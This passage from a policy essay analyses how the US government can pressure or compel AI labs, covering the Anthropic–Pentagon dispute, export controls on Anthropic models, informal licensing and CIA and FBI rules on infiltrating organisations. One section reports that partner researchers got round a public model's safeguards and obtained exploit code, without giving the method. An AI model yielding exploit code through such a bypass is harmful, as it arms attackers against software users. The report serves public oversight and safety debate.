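The second point is really a complaint about Congress. If the law on surveillance is out of date, legislators can change it. A private contract is an odd substitute because it binds one supplier and lapses when the company changes its mind, as Google did. The limits are also unclear in borderline cases. Reasonable people could disagree about how much data makes surveillance "mass", or how much supervision stops a weapon from being autonomous, and Anthropic wanted its own terms to govern the answer. The point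 about reliability is stronger, but it supports a limit that expires once the model passes suitable tests, which the Pentagon can run itself.

Neither objection shows that Anthropic had to sell on the Pentagon's terms, because a company can be entitled to refuse a contract even if its reasons are poor.

### Ties that go beyond the contract

The government and the labs are closer than the lawsuit suggests. While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other officials were trying to get Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. According to Lin's order, Amodei discussed Mythos with senior White House officials on 17 April, and news reports around the same time said that the NSA had begun to deploy it. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was therefore apparently adopting a model from a company that the rest of the department was treating as a threat. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic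 blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that in May the government's lawyers defended the designation in court while the administration worked out how to use Mythos against cyber threats.

The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic has engineers inside the NSA, which would be a closer tie than a software licence. Engineers who help with operations learn what the agency needs, and the agency comes to rely on people whom the company can withdraw. But the company's owners remain in charge and its managers know that their staff are there, so the arrangement is evidence of dependence, probably in both directions, and not of state control.

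People also move between the government and AI companies. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels, including OpenAI's chief product officer and Meta's chief technology officer. Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a White House deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term, to its board in February 2026, about two weeks before Trump ordered agencies to drop the company. Former officials can explain the government to a lab and introduce it to current officials, but Liddell's appointment evidently did not protect Anthropic.

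More recently, the US government has begun taking shares in companies. In August 2025 the Trump administration turned about $8.9 billion in federal support for Intel into a stake of just under 10 per cent. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so the stake gives it less formal control than China's golden share in ByteDance's subsidiary. The US government also has a golden share in US Steel, which lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters.

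In June 2026, Trump expressed interest in taking stakes in AI labs, but no purchase is publicly known. A passive holding like the one in Intel would not have let Hegseth rewrite Anthropic's terms. It could still change the government's behaviour, because a government that owned part of one lab would profit from excluding that lab's competitor from federal work.

### How separate the labs are

Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon, sued it within two weeks of the ban and won a court order 17 days later. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did 149 former judges. No Chinese company is known to have fought the security services in court. This is good evidence that American labs are legally separate from the state and that the separation matters in practice.

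Anthropic's case is weaker evidence that refusing is safe. The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, but Anthropic estimated that the government's full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about the designation, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The government argued that Anthropic was doing well, citing its rising valuation. Judge Lin replied that her injunction had prevented most of the harm.

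Anthropic could also withstand a long case, because most of its customers had nothing to do with the military and parts of the government wanted Mythos. A small lab that sold mainly to defence contractors would have had the same rights but would probably have signed.

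## How the United States can compel an AI company

The US government can issue orders to an AI lab even if the lab has turned down a government contract. Its main powers to do so come from three laws, none of which Congress designed for AI models. So officials have to argue that older terms such as "materials", "transactions" and "technology" cover a model or access to it.

| Power | What the government can do | Trigger | Review |
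|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950): priority orders | Make a company accept an order and fill it before others | The order promotes "national defense", broadly defined | Courts, if the company sues or defends a prosecution |
| Defense Production Act: information demands | Require reports, records and testimony | Officials need the information to carry out the act | Courts, as above |
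| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Block transactions and freeze property in which a foreigner has an interest | The president declares an emergency over a threat largely from abroad | Courts; Congress can end the emergency, but the president can veto its resolution |
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Require a licence before goods, software or technology reach foreigners | The Commerce Department identifies a security risk that the rules cover | Courts, on narrow grounds |

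### The Defense Production Act

In February, Hegseth threatened to use this act to get Claude without Anthropic's restrictions. Using it to order Claude as Anthropic already sold it would have been fairly ordinary, since that would only have put the Pentagon ahead of other customers. Anyone who wilfully refuses such an order risks a fine of up to $10,000, a small sum for an AI lab, or up to a year in prison.

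Removing the restrictions is harder to justify. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the customer will not accept its regular terms of sale, or if it does not supply the item. Anthropic could argue that its limits on use are regular terms, and that a Claude retrained to ignore them would be a new product. The government could reply that it wanted the same model under a different contract, which is plausible if the limits exist only in the contract but much weaker if the company would have to retrain the model. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court has ruled on the question.

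In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from companies. The order required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report on their training, who held the model weights and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A later president could restore the requirement without a new AI law, as long as Congress keeps renewing the act, which it has to do every few years.

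### Emergency economic powers

The emergency powers act covers only property or transactions that involve a foreign interest. It is therefore useful for stopping a lab's dealings with foreign customers or investors, but a poor basis for ordering an American lab to stop training a model or hand over its weights.

The act also exempts "informational materials", such as films and publications. In 2020 federal judges blocked Trump's attempt to use it against TikTok partly for that reason, and an AI lab could likewise argue that a chatbot's answers are exempt. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorise tariffs, which suggests that the justices would hesitate to read the same general wording as authorising a licensing system for AI models.

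### Export controls and the foreign-national rule

Export controls can apply even when nothing leaves the country. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). If a company in San Francisco lets an Indian engineer read controlled source code, it has exported the code to India. Permanent residents and people with refugee status or asylum do not count as foreign persons.

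The Commerce Department normally sets export controls by publishing rules, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for particular exports as soon as the company receives it. The department has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In June 2026 it used one against an AI model for the first time.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

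On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

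Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before exporting either model anywhere or giving any "foreign person" access, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

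Officials and the company disagree about what happened before the letter. Sacks, the former AI czar, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a bypass that made Fable usable as a "cyber weapon", and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness". Another official complained that the company had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and unreachable. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. According to the source, the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and the company never refused to fix anything.

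These accounts may be compatible. A company might well hesitate to withdraw its main new product within 90 minutes without seeing the evidence, and officials might describe that hesitation as a refusal.

Anthropic and the government also disagree about how dangerous the flaws were. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described them as minor and already known. The company later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but rivals could check it, and the government has published no evidence that the danger was more serious. Still, officials had reason to take a reported bypass of Fable's safeguards seriously before they knew how far it went. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws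 than all but the most skilled human experts, and only Fable's safeguards kept those abilities from the public.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

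Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, he did so after Anthropic had agreed to three conditions:

- to look for security risks and deal with them
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

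Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also publicly promised to give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work with, and computing power for their research.

The letter's formal purpose was to keep technology from foreigners, but the new classifier also applies to Americans, and the conditions cover models Anthropic has not yet built. The 18-day order therefore gave the government some continuing influence over the company's releases without a published rule.

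### Was the order lawful?

Before the letter became public, the lawyer Brian Egan wrote in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* that its legal authority was most likely the Export Control Reform Act. He noted that "is informed" letters were routine in the chip trade, but considered the breadth of this one unprecedented because it barred every foreign national from models that had not been under any export control.

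Egan also thought it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and said that the Pentagon's earlier designation was leading some people to suspect a vendetta. The Commerce Department could end the speculation by publishing what the threat was and what a company must do about it. But he added that unless the government was willing to consider broader safety rules for AI, the department might be able to use only private, one-off orders.

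Lutnick based the letter on a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence, and on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies. Egan had expected it to rest on a power to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies several problems with Lutnick's legal basis. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order also covered a Canadian customer and a British employee. The Commerce Department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

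Fable's users never received its weights, which stayed on servers Anthropic controlled. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if the department already had that power. Rozenshtein nevertheless considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Controlled "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers might sometimes qualify, for example if they helped someone build a hacking tool.

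On that theory, the government could restrict the dangerous answers, but it could justify a complete ban on foreign access only if Anthropic's filters were inadequate. I find this the most persuasive defence of the order, but it depends on the same disputed facts about the bypass. It also does little to explain why Anthropic's foreign engineers should lose access, since the company might need them to repair the filters.

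The department also used an unusually light procedure. Members of Congress asked in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether it had followed the interagency and public-notice process for controls on emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026).

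Companies have limited ways to challenge such a letter. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the law that normally lets courts set aside arbitrary agency action, so a challenger generally has to show that officials went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that officials had gone beyond the statute. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which probably removed most of what Legion wanted the court to stop.

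### The June executive order

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, the source of both the voluntary testing arrangement and the NSA's classified benchmark. The NSA's director uses the benchmark to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model is covered and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early.

The government's window of up to 30 days comes before the release to those partners. The public launch may come later, so the window does not limit the total delay. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) says the White House cancelled a signing ceremony for that version after Sacks and other technology leaders reportedly objected.

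Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but this does not rule out the government blocking one. Another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, so Lutnick could use export controls without violating the order. The order also gives companies no rights they can enforce in court.

According to a separate analysis in Just Security, Trump could not have used the order to create a compulsory system in any case, because it relies on no particular statute and courts would probably be quick to stop a permit scheme without one.

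### Is it licensing in practice?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government has created a licensing system anyway. He says officials now set the standards for powerful models, decide who gets them early and influence when the public does, and that the action against Anthropic showed other labs what might happen if they refused. Critics on the right agree, and the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the letter as the preclearance that the executive order had disclaimed.

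Conner's best evidence is the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request before a release. On 26 June, OpenAI gave the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. It said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July, the administration gave what Axios called a "green light" for a broad launch.

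Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had planned an open launch and changed it at the government's request. So the request clearly caused this delay, although labs sometimes release models in stages for their own reasons. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had seen what the government could do to a competitor.

This doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. The government would have needed a legal basis to stop it, and the best one available was an untested reading of export law. Anthropic had also launched Fable 5 without any known approval, after giving officials a preview. But HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) points out that Anthropic cooperated before the launch and still received the letter, which weakens the idea that the process is safely voluntary.

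"Licensing in practice" is therefore a fair description of how the government treated the strongest closed models that summer, as long as it doesn't suggest an orderly system. A normal licensing law sets out what standard applicants must meet, when they can expect an answer and where they can appeal. The administration finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not establish which models it covered, who had seen it or whether labs could share covered models with foreign governments. If VandeHei is right that the administration rejected or pulled back several models, the system has since become stricter.

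Federal purchasing could make the framework compulsory more quietly. Tillipman expects agencies to favour suppliers that take part, and perhaps later to require participation. Prime contractors could pass the requirement on to labs that have no government contract. She points to FedRAMP, a security programme for cloud services that began as guidance, soon became in practice a condition of selling to federal agencies, and was eventually written into law. A lab with few government customers could resist this pressure much more easily than an export-control letter.

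### The bills before Congress

Congress could replace these improvised methods with a law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and create a full licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

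The SAFE AI Act would involve the government most deeply in how the companies operate. It would put government evaluators inside them and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But it is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

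In its statement on the June order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set by statute.

### Could the president take over a lab?

In April 1952, during the Korean War, a strike threatened to stop American steel production. President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills, and the companies sued. In June, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure. The president's role as commander in chief did not let him take private property to keep factories running, even in wartime.

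Courts now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. Truman was in the weakest position because in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents a similar power to seize factories.

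A president would therefore need a statute to seize a lab today. The Defense Production Act originally allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. Two other mobilisation laws still allow the government to take over a plant that refuses a military order. One applies only in war or when war is imminent. The other, part of the Selective Service Act of 1948, covers goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme. A chatbot with millions of civilian users does not fit that description, though a military version might.

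Even a lawful seizure would be expensive, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, and the leading labs are worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The government would also have to persuade the engineers to stay.

Under *Youngstown*, the June letter is easier to defend than a seizure, because Lutnick could at least cite a statute. The government would lose that advantage if a court decided that the statute does not cover remote use of a model. The unfinished Remote Access Security Act would then be some evidence that Congress had not yet granted the power, though weaker evidence than its decision in 1947.

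A court might also be less able to undo the seizure of a lab than that of a steel mill. Truman gave the mills back after the 1952 ruling. A judge could order the government to return a lab's offices and computers, but officials might already have copied the model weights, and it would be very hard to prove that they had deleted every copy.

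## Rules against US intelligence officers secretly joining private organisations

An intelligence agency could place someone inside an AI lab without telling the lab's managers, who would then have no chance to challenge it as they could an export-control letter. American rules use the term "undisclosed participation" for joining or taking part in an organisation on behalf of an intelligence agency without telling the organisation's responsible officials. The rules do not ban the practice, but they come close to barring the CIA from using it to find out what an American company is doing.

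### Why the rules exist

When Congress created the CIA in 1947, many members feared an American secret police. The National Security Act therefore denied the agency police, subpoena and law-enforcement powers, and any "internal security functions". But it did not clearly stop the CIA from using American organisations for its work abroad.

In February 1967 the magazine *Ramparts* revealed that the CIA had secretly funded the National Student Association, a federation of American student governments, since the early 1950s. The agency wanted American students to counter Soviet-backed groups at international meetings, and it passed the money through foundations. Some of the association's leaders knew about the funding and had promised to keep it secret, but ordinary members did not know. President Johnson then adopted a policy against secret federal funding of educational and voluntary organisations.

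In December 1974 The New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on the anti-war movement, and the Senate then set up an investigating committee under Senator Frank Church. In 1975 and 1976 the Church Committee found that the CIA had put informants into peace and civil-rights groups in Washington. The informants were at first meant to warn of demonstrations that might threaten CIA buildings, but they soon began reporting on the groups' leaders, money and plans. In another programme, CHAOS, agents joined radical groups to gain credentials for spying abroad, and some reported on the Americans they met. The FBI had used informants to disrupt political groups as well as watch them.

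The committee also found that the CIA was using several hundred academics at more than 100 American institutions. At most of these institutions, only the academics involved knew of the CIA link.

President Ford issued the first general rule in February 1976, two months before the committee published its final report. He barred foreign intelligence agencies from infiltrating an organisation in the United States to report on or influence it, unless the organisation consisted mainly of foreigners and acted for a foreign power.

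Carter (1978), in *Executive Order 12036*, made disclosure the norm but allowed more exceptions. An agency head could keep an officer's affiliation secret after finding this essential to a lawful purpose, subject to the attorney general's review. The attorney general also had to approve each type of undisclosed participation and describe it in a public document, except in FBI investigations or when the group was foreign-controlled. Carter kept the ban on influencing organisations that officers secretly joined but dropped Ford's flat ban on reporting on them.

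Ronald Reagan replaced Carter's order with *Executive Order 12333* (1981), which George W. Bush amended in 2008 and which still governs the Intelligence Community. Unlike Carter's order, it does not require a public list of the permitted types of secret participation, or provide for the attorney general to review each finding that secrecy is essential.

### Section 2.9, clause by clause

Section 2.9 of the order contains the rule on undisclosed participation. It applies to anyone "acting on behalf of" an intelligence agency, so it covers paid informants and contractors as well as officers. A former officer may take a job at a lab, provided he or she no longer works for the agency. The hires from the CIA that Constantin described at OpenAI are therefore not evidence of undisclosed participation.

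**Disclosure.** Someone who joins an organisation on behalf of a US intelligence agency must normally reveal the connection to "appropriate officials of the organization". Under the CIA's procedures, telling one official is enough if that official has authority to act for the organisation in the matter. A lab's head of security might qualify, and then the engineers, and perhaps the board, would not have to be told. The CIA's arrangement with the student association might have passed this test, because some of the association's leaders knew about it.

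**Approved procedures.** An agency can waive disclosure only under written procedures that its head, or the head of its department, has established. The attorney general must approve the procedures after consulting the director of national intelligence, who oversees the Intelligence Community.

The agency head or a designee must also find that the participation is essential to achieving lawful purposes. The agency that wants the operation therefore decides whether it meets this test. The order does not define "essential". The fullest public explanation is in the CIA's *Procedures Relating to Undisclosed Participation in Domestic Organizations* (1979), written under Carter's order. Officials had to consider how important the activity was, whether it would work if the CIA disclosed its role, and whether disclosure would expose other officers. They also had to weigh any harm, including embarrassment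 to other people.

Nobody acting for a US intelligence agency may secretly take part in an organisation to influence it or its members, except in two cases. The first is when the person takes part on the FBI's behalf as part of a lawful investigation. The second is when the organisation consists mainly of people who are not US persons and the agency reasonably believes it is acting for a foreign power.

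The CIA interprets this ban strictly in a fact sheet on its current procedures. An undercover officer may not propose a new policy, suggest a course of action or try to persuade members to change an established practice. Those terms would seem to rule out working as an AI researcher, since much of the job is suggesting what to try next.

### Why a lab counts as a US person

Section 2.9 protects any organisation in the United States, whoever owns it. Most American labs have additional protection as US persons, a category that includes companies incorporated in the country unless a foreign government directs and controls them. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so they qualify even if many of their engineers are foreign citizens.

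Under the CIA's procedures, a foreign subsidiary is not a US person, even if an American company owns all of it. Google DeepMind's British company is therefore not a US person, unlike Google itself, although its American employees keep their own protection. A Chinese lab's Delaware subsidiary would be a US person, even under private Chinese ownership, unless a foreign government directed and controlled it.

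US-person status matters mainly because section 2.3 limits what agencies may collect about US persons. The CIA may collect "significant" foreign intelligence inside the country, but not to learn about US persons' domestic activities. The order defines foreign intelligence as information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organisations or people, or of international terrorists, so an American lab's progress on its own model does not qualify.

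This rule depends on the purpose of the investigation. The CIA may learn something about an American lab while legitimately investigating a Chinese one, but it may not use the Chinese lab as a pretext for investigating the American one.

### The CIA's ladder of approvals

The CIA's current procedures took effect in March 2017 and replaced rules that in some cases had barely changed since 1982. The full text, *Central Intelligence Agency Intelligence Activities*, is public. Section 9.3 requires approval from more senior officials for more intrusive secret participation in organisations.

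| What the officer does without disclosing the CIA connection | Who must approve it |
|---|---|
| Attends an open event, or uses a public website, that does not ask for affiliation | Nobody |
| Attends an open event that asks for affiliation, or joins a body solely for training | A supervisor |
| Attends a closed event solely to maintain cover | The chief of one of two CIA units, the National Resources Division or the Global Deployment Center |
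| Joins an international organisation, or one whose relevant officials are foreign | The deputy director for operations |
| Asks an organisation's employee or member for help without telling its officials | The CIA's deputy director |
| Joins any other organisation | The CIA's director, with the general counsel's agreement, case by case |
| Joins in order to influence the organisation | The same two officials, and only if it consists mainly of non-US persons and acts for a foreign power |

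An officer who has approval to join an organisation needs further approval to collect information about US persons, unless the information is public or someone volunteers it. An answer to a question can count as volunteered, but information that a person gathers on the officer's instructions cannot. An officer could therefore learn a lot through friendly conversation, but according to the CIA's fact sheet, questioning a particular member to obtain specific information requires separate approval.

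The 2017 rules are looser than the 1979 ones in some respects. Under the 1979 rules, no approval could last more than twelve months. The deputy director can now authorise approaches to an organisation's employees for up to three years, although a unit chief must still approve each person who makes such an approach. In 1979 the attorney general also had to approve any attempt to influence a foreign-controlled group, but the CIA now makes that decision itself.

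Using a lab's name as cover is a related problem. An undated version of the CIA's *Procedures Relating to Undisclosed Participation in Domestic Organizations* required employees to get an American organisation's consent before falsely claiming to work for it. The version the CIA adopted in July 1979 does not include that clause.

The CIA said in its 2017 announcement that its officers "generally disclose their affiliation" when they deal with American organisations. It published no figures, so outsiders can't check how often officers make exceptions.

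### The FBI's and the Pentagon's rules

Executive Order 12333 makes the FBI responsible for coordinating counter-espionage and the secret collection of intelligence from human sources inside the United States, and the CIA responsible for coordinating both abroad. The FBI's internal guide defines undisclosed participation much as the order does, and its definition covers informants who join a group on the bureau's behalf.

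The methods the FBI may use depend on how much evidence it has. Under the attorney general's 2008 guidelines, agents can use informants in an "assessment", which requires an authorised purpose but no particular factual suspicion. To run an undercover operation, they must first open an investigation. A preliminary investigation requires only information or an allegation that a crime or a threat to national security may exist, while a full one requires specific facts that reasonably indicate such a crime or threat. In national-security cases, undercover operations involving religious or political organisations also need approval from FBI headquarters, after a review that includes Justice Department lawyers. This extra requirement would not normally apply to operations involving an AI company.

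The Pentagon's 1982 regulation barred its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, from secretly joining organisations in the United States to collect foreign intelligence from or about a US person. This was stricter than the CIA's present rules, which let the director approve such an operation if it has a proper foreign purpose. A manual replaced that part of the regulation in 2016, and Order 12333 still requires the Pentagon's agencies to have approved procedures and an essential purpose.

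The three sets of rules differ mainly in what each agency may investigate. The FBI has a law-enforcement role that the CIA lacks by statute, and section 2.2 of the order exempts authorised law enforcement. The FBI can therefore legally justify placing someone inside an American company much more easily, as long as it has a real case.

### An example: how close is a lab to a dangerous capability?

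Suppose the CIA wants to know how close an American lab is to building a model that can break widely used encryption. The lab is a Delaware corporation, and nobody suspects it of a crime or of working for a foreign power.

CIA officers can openly ask a lab for information, and the lab can refuse. If the officers identify themselves and the lab answers willingly, the procedures do not require a supervisor to approve the request, although it still needs a purpose within the CIA's mission. Such contact is already easy. *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* (Stan, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that a new CIA unit briefs American labs on China's AI work. The briefings reportedly cover where China is advancing or struggling and which American technologies Chinese spies are targeting. The Post could not confirm which companies take part, but officials said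 that Congress knows.

Officers can also read the lab's papers, attend its public talks and subscribe to its models without anyone's approval, since the procedures treat anything the public can buy as publicly available. But they learn little this way about a model the lab has not released.

An invitation-only workshop would be more useful. The chief of the National Resources Division could let an officer attend secretly, but only to maintain cover. Attending to find out how far the lab has got would need separate approval from a more senior official.

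If the officer then wanted to approach one of the lab's engineers in private, the CIA's deputy director could approve this without telling the lab, but only for an authorised intelligence activity. Asking the engineer about a Chinese researcher he met at a conference could qualify, but asking how well his own employer's model breaks encryption would fall under the ban on collecting foreign intelligence to learn about Americans' domestic activities.

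The CIA needs its director's approval and its general counsel's agreement to get an officer secretly hired as an engineer at an AI lab. Both should refuse, because the purpose is domestic. They would also struggle to call the operation essential, since the CIA could ask the lab openly or go to CAISI or the NSA, which already test frontier models. If the officer were hired, the ban on influencing the lab would make the engineering job very difficult to do.

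The CIA would gain little by asking another agency to join an organisation secretly on its behalf. It may not ask a foreign service, such as a British or Israeli one, to do what the CIA's own rules forbid. It can send the FBI a formal request that names the target and explains why the FBI should act, but the FBI needs its own authority, and in this case it has no crime or threat to investigate. When the FBI collects foreign intelligence unrelated to a crime or threat, the 2008 guidelines require it to deal with US persons openly and with their consent as far as practicable. Separate legal tests apply to electronic surveillance and compelled records.

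The CIA's lawyers might reply that information about the lab's work is foreign intelligence, because if Chinese spies could steal the model, what the lab has built affects what China will soon be able to do. This is the best argument for secret entry, but it would make almost any valuable American research a legitimate target, leaving very little of the limit in section 2.3. A careful general counsel should reject it unless the CIA had evidence about a particular foreign operation and wanted information about that operation.

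An officer would still need approval to join the lab in an emergency. The procedures let officers skip some approvals for collecting information when a life is in danger or delay would seriously harm national security, but this exception does not mention joining organisations. An officer could more plausibly use it to question an existing source quickly than to take a job at the lab.

### If a foreign service may have an agent inside

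Suppose the CIA learns from a source abroad that a foreign intelligence service has recruited one of the lab's engineers. The lab is still a US person, but the government now has grounds to suspect someone inside it of a crime.

The danger is plausible. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with Chinese technology theft. Constantin quotes the chief executive of the security company Strider as saying that foreign spies target big technology companies "in the same way" they target countries. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems for China's benefit.

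The CIA can pass on what it knows and keep investigating the foreign service abroad, but the 1947 ban on internal-security functions prevents it from running its own security operation inside the lab. The FBI can open an investigation, recruit one of the suspect's colleagues or place an undercover employee in the team. The recruit or undercover employee may also influence events, for example by persuading colleagues to move the suspect to a project with only harmless files. The CIA would be forbidden to exert this kind of influence unless the lab itself met the foreign-power exception.

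The FBI would probably tell someone at the lab anyway, because it would need access logs, a believable job for its undercover employee and help protecting the real model weights. If a suitable official at the lab knows about the operation, the employee's participation no longer legally counts as undisclosed. The FBI would have a good reason to tell no one at the company only if it suspected the managers too.

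The CIA might also get an answer to its original question through the investigation. To assess the damage, agents would have to learn what the suspect had access to, which could include the encryption work. Order 12333 lets agencies share information so that the recipient can decide whether it is relevant and may be kept. This is legitimate if the espionage case is real, but it also gives officials a reason to see espionage where there is little evidence of it, and a preliminary investigation does not require much.

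### How strong is the limit?

A lab that discovered a CIA officer on its staff could not sue under Order 12333, because section 3.7 rules out any right enforceable against the government. The CIA's procedures contain a similar clause. The lab could try to sue under a statute or the Constitution, but it would need to show a concrete injury. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the Army's monitoring of civilian protest by five votes to four, because the plaintiffs complained mainly that the existence of the monitoring discouraged free speech. A lab that had lost trade secrets might find it easier to show a concrete injury.

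The president can also change the order without Congress, and perhaps without telling the public. After President Bush's warrantless wiretapping became known, Senator Russ Feingold said the administration apparently considered its actions "a tacit amendment" of Order 12333, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In December 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed a Justice Department legal opinion that a president who departs from an executive order has not violated it but "modified or waived it". The two senators introduced a bill to prohibit secret changes, but Congress did not pass it. By the opinion's reasoning, a president could approve an infiltration that section 2.9 forbids without changing the published text, although he could not waive the 1947 act in this way.

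Contracts are another weak point. Section 2.7 lets agencies buy goods and services from American companies without revealing who the customer is, if they do so for authorised intelligence purposes. Carter's order was stricter, because the company's officials normally had to know, and the agency could hide its role only where this was necessary to protect cover. Under the present rule, a CIA front company could hire a lab to adapt a model, and the lab might never find out whom it was working for. Universities have more protection, because appropriate university officials must consent to the contract. A customer sees much less of a lab than an employee does, and the CIA would still be barred from using the contract to investigate the lab's domestic work, but the lab would be unlikely to notice if it did.

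The CIA does not publish individual approvals, so the public cannot tell how many infiltrations of American companies the director has approved, if any. No case involving an AI lab is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that there has been none.

An unlawful infiltration would, however, need help from several people inside the government who could object. The CIA's general counsel has to agree, and its inspector general can investigate afterwards. The Senate confirms both. Employees have a duty to report unlawful activity, and the Justice Department must approve any substantive change to the procedures. By law, the agencies must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". Operations do not each need the committees' advance approval, but the committees can demand explanations and cut budgets.

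These controls are much better than leaving the decision to the officer who wants the information. They should usually stop an ambitious manager who hopes to place a source in a lab, because the request has to go to more senior people who have little to gain from it and would fear a scandal. They would be much weaker against a president who had chosen a compliant CIA director, general counsel and attorney general, especially if the congressional committees were also friendly.

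### Changes in 2025 and 2026

There is no publicly known amendment from 2025 or 2026 to section 2.9 or to the CIA's 2017 procedures, although a secret waiver would not change the published text. The people who enforce the rules have changed more. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. He also removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it without a quorum. In 2017 the CIA had named that board among the outside bodies it was accountable to. *The Anti-Corruption Tracker* (Schulkin, Markopoulos and Nir, 2026) follows what it calls the "erosion or dismantling" of oversight across the executive branch.

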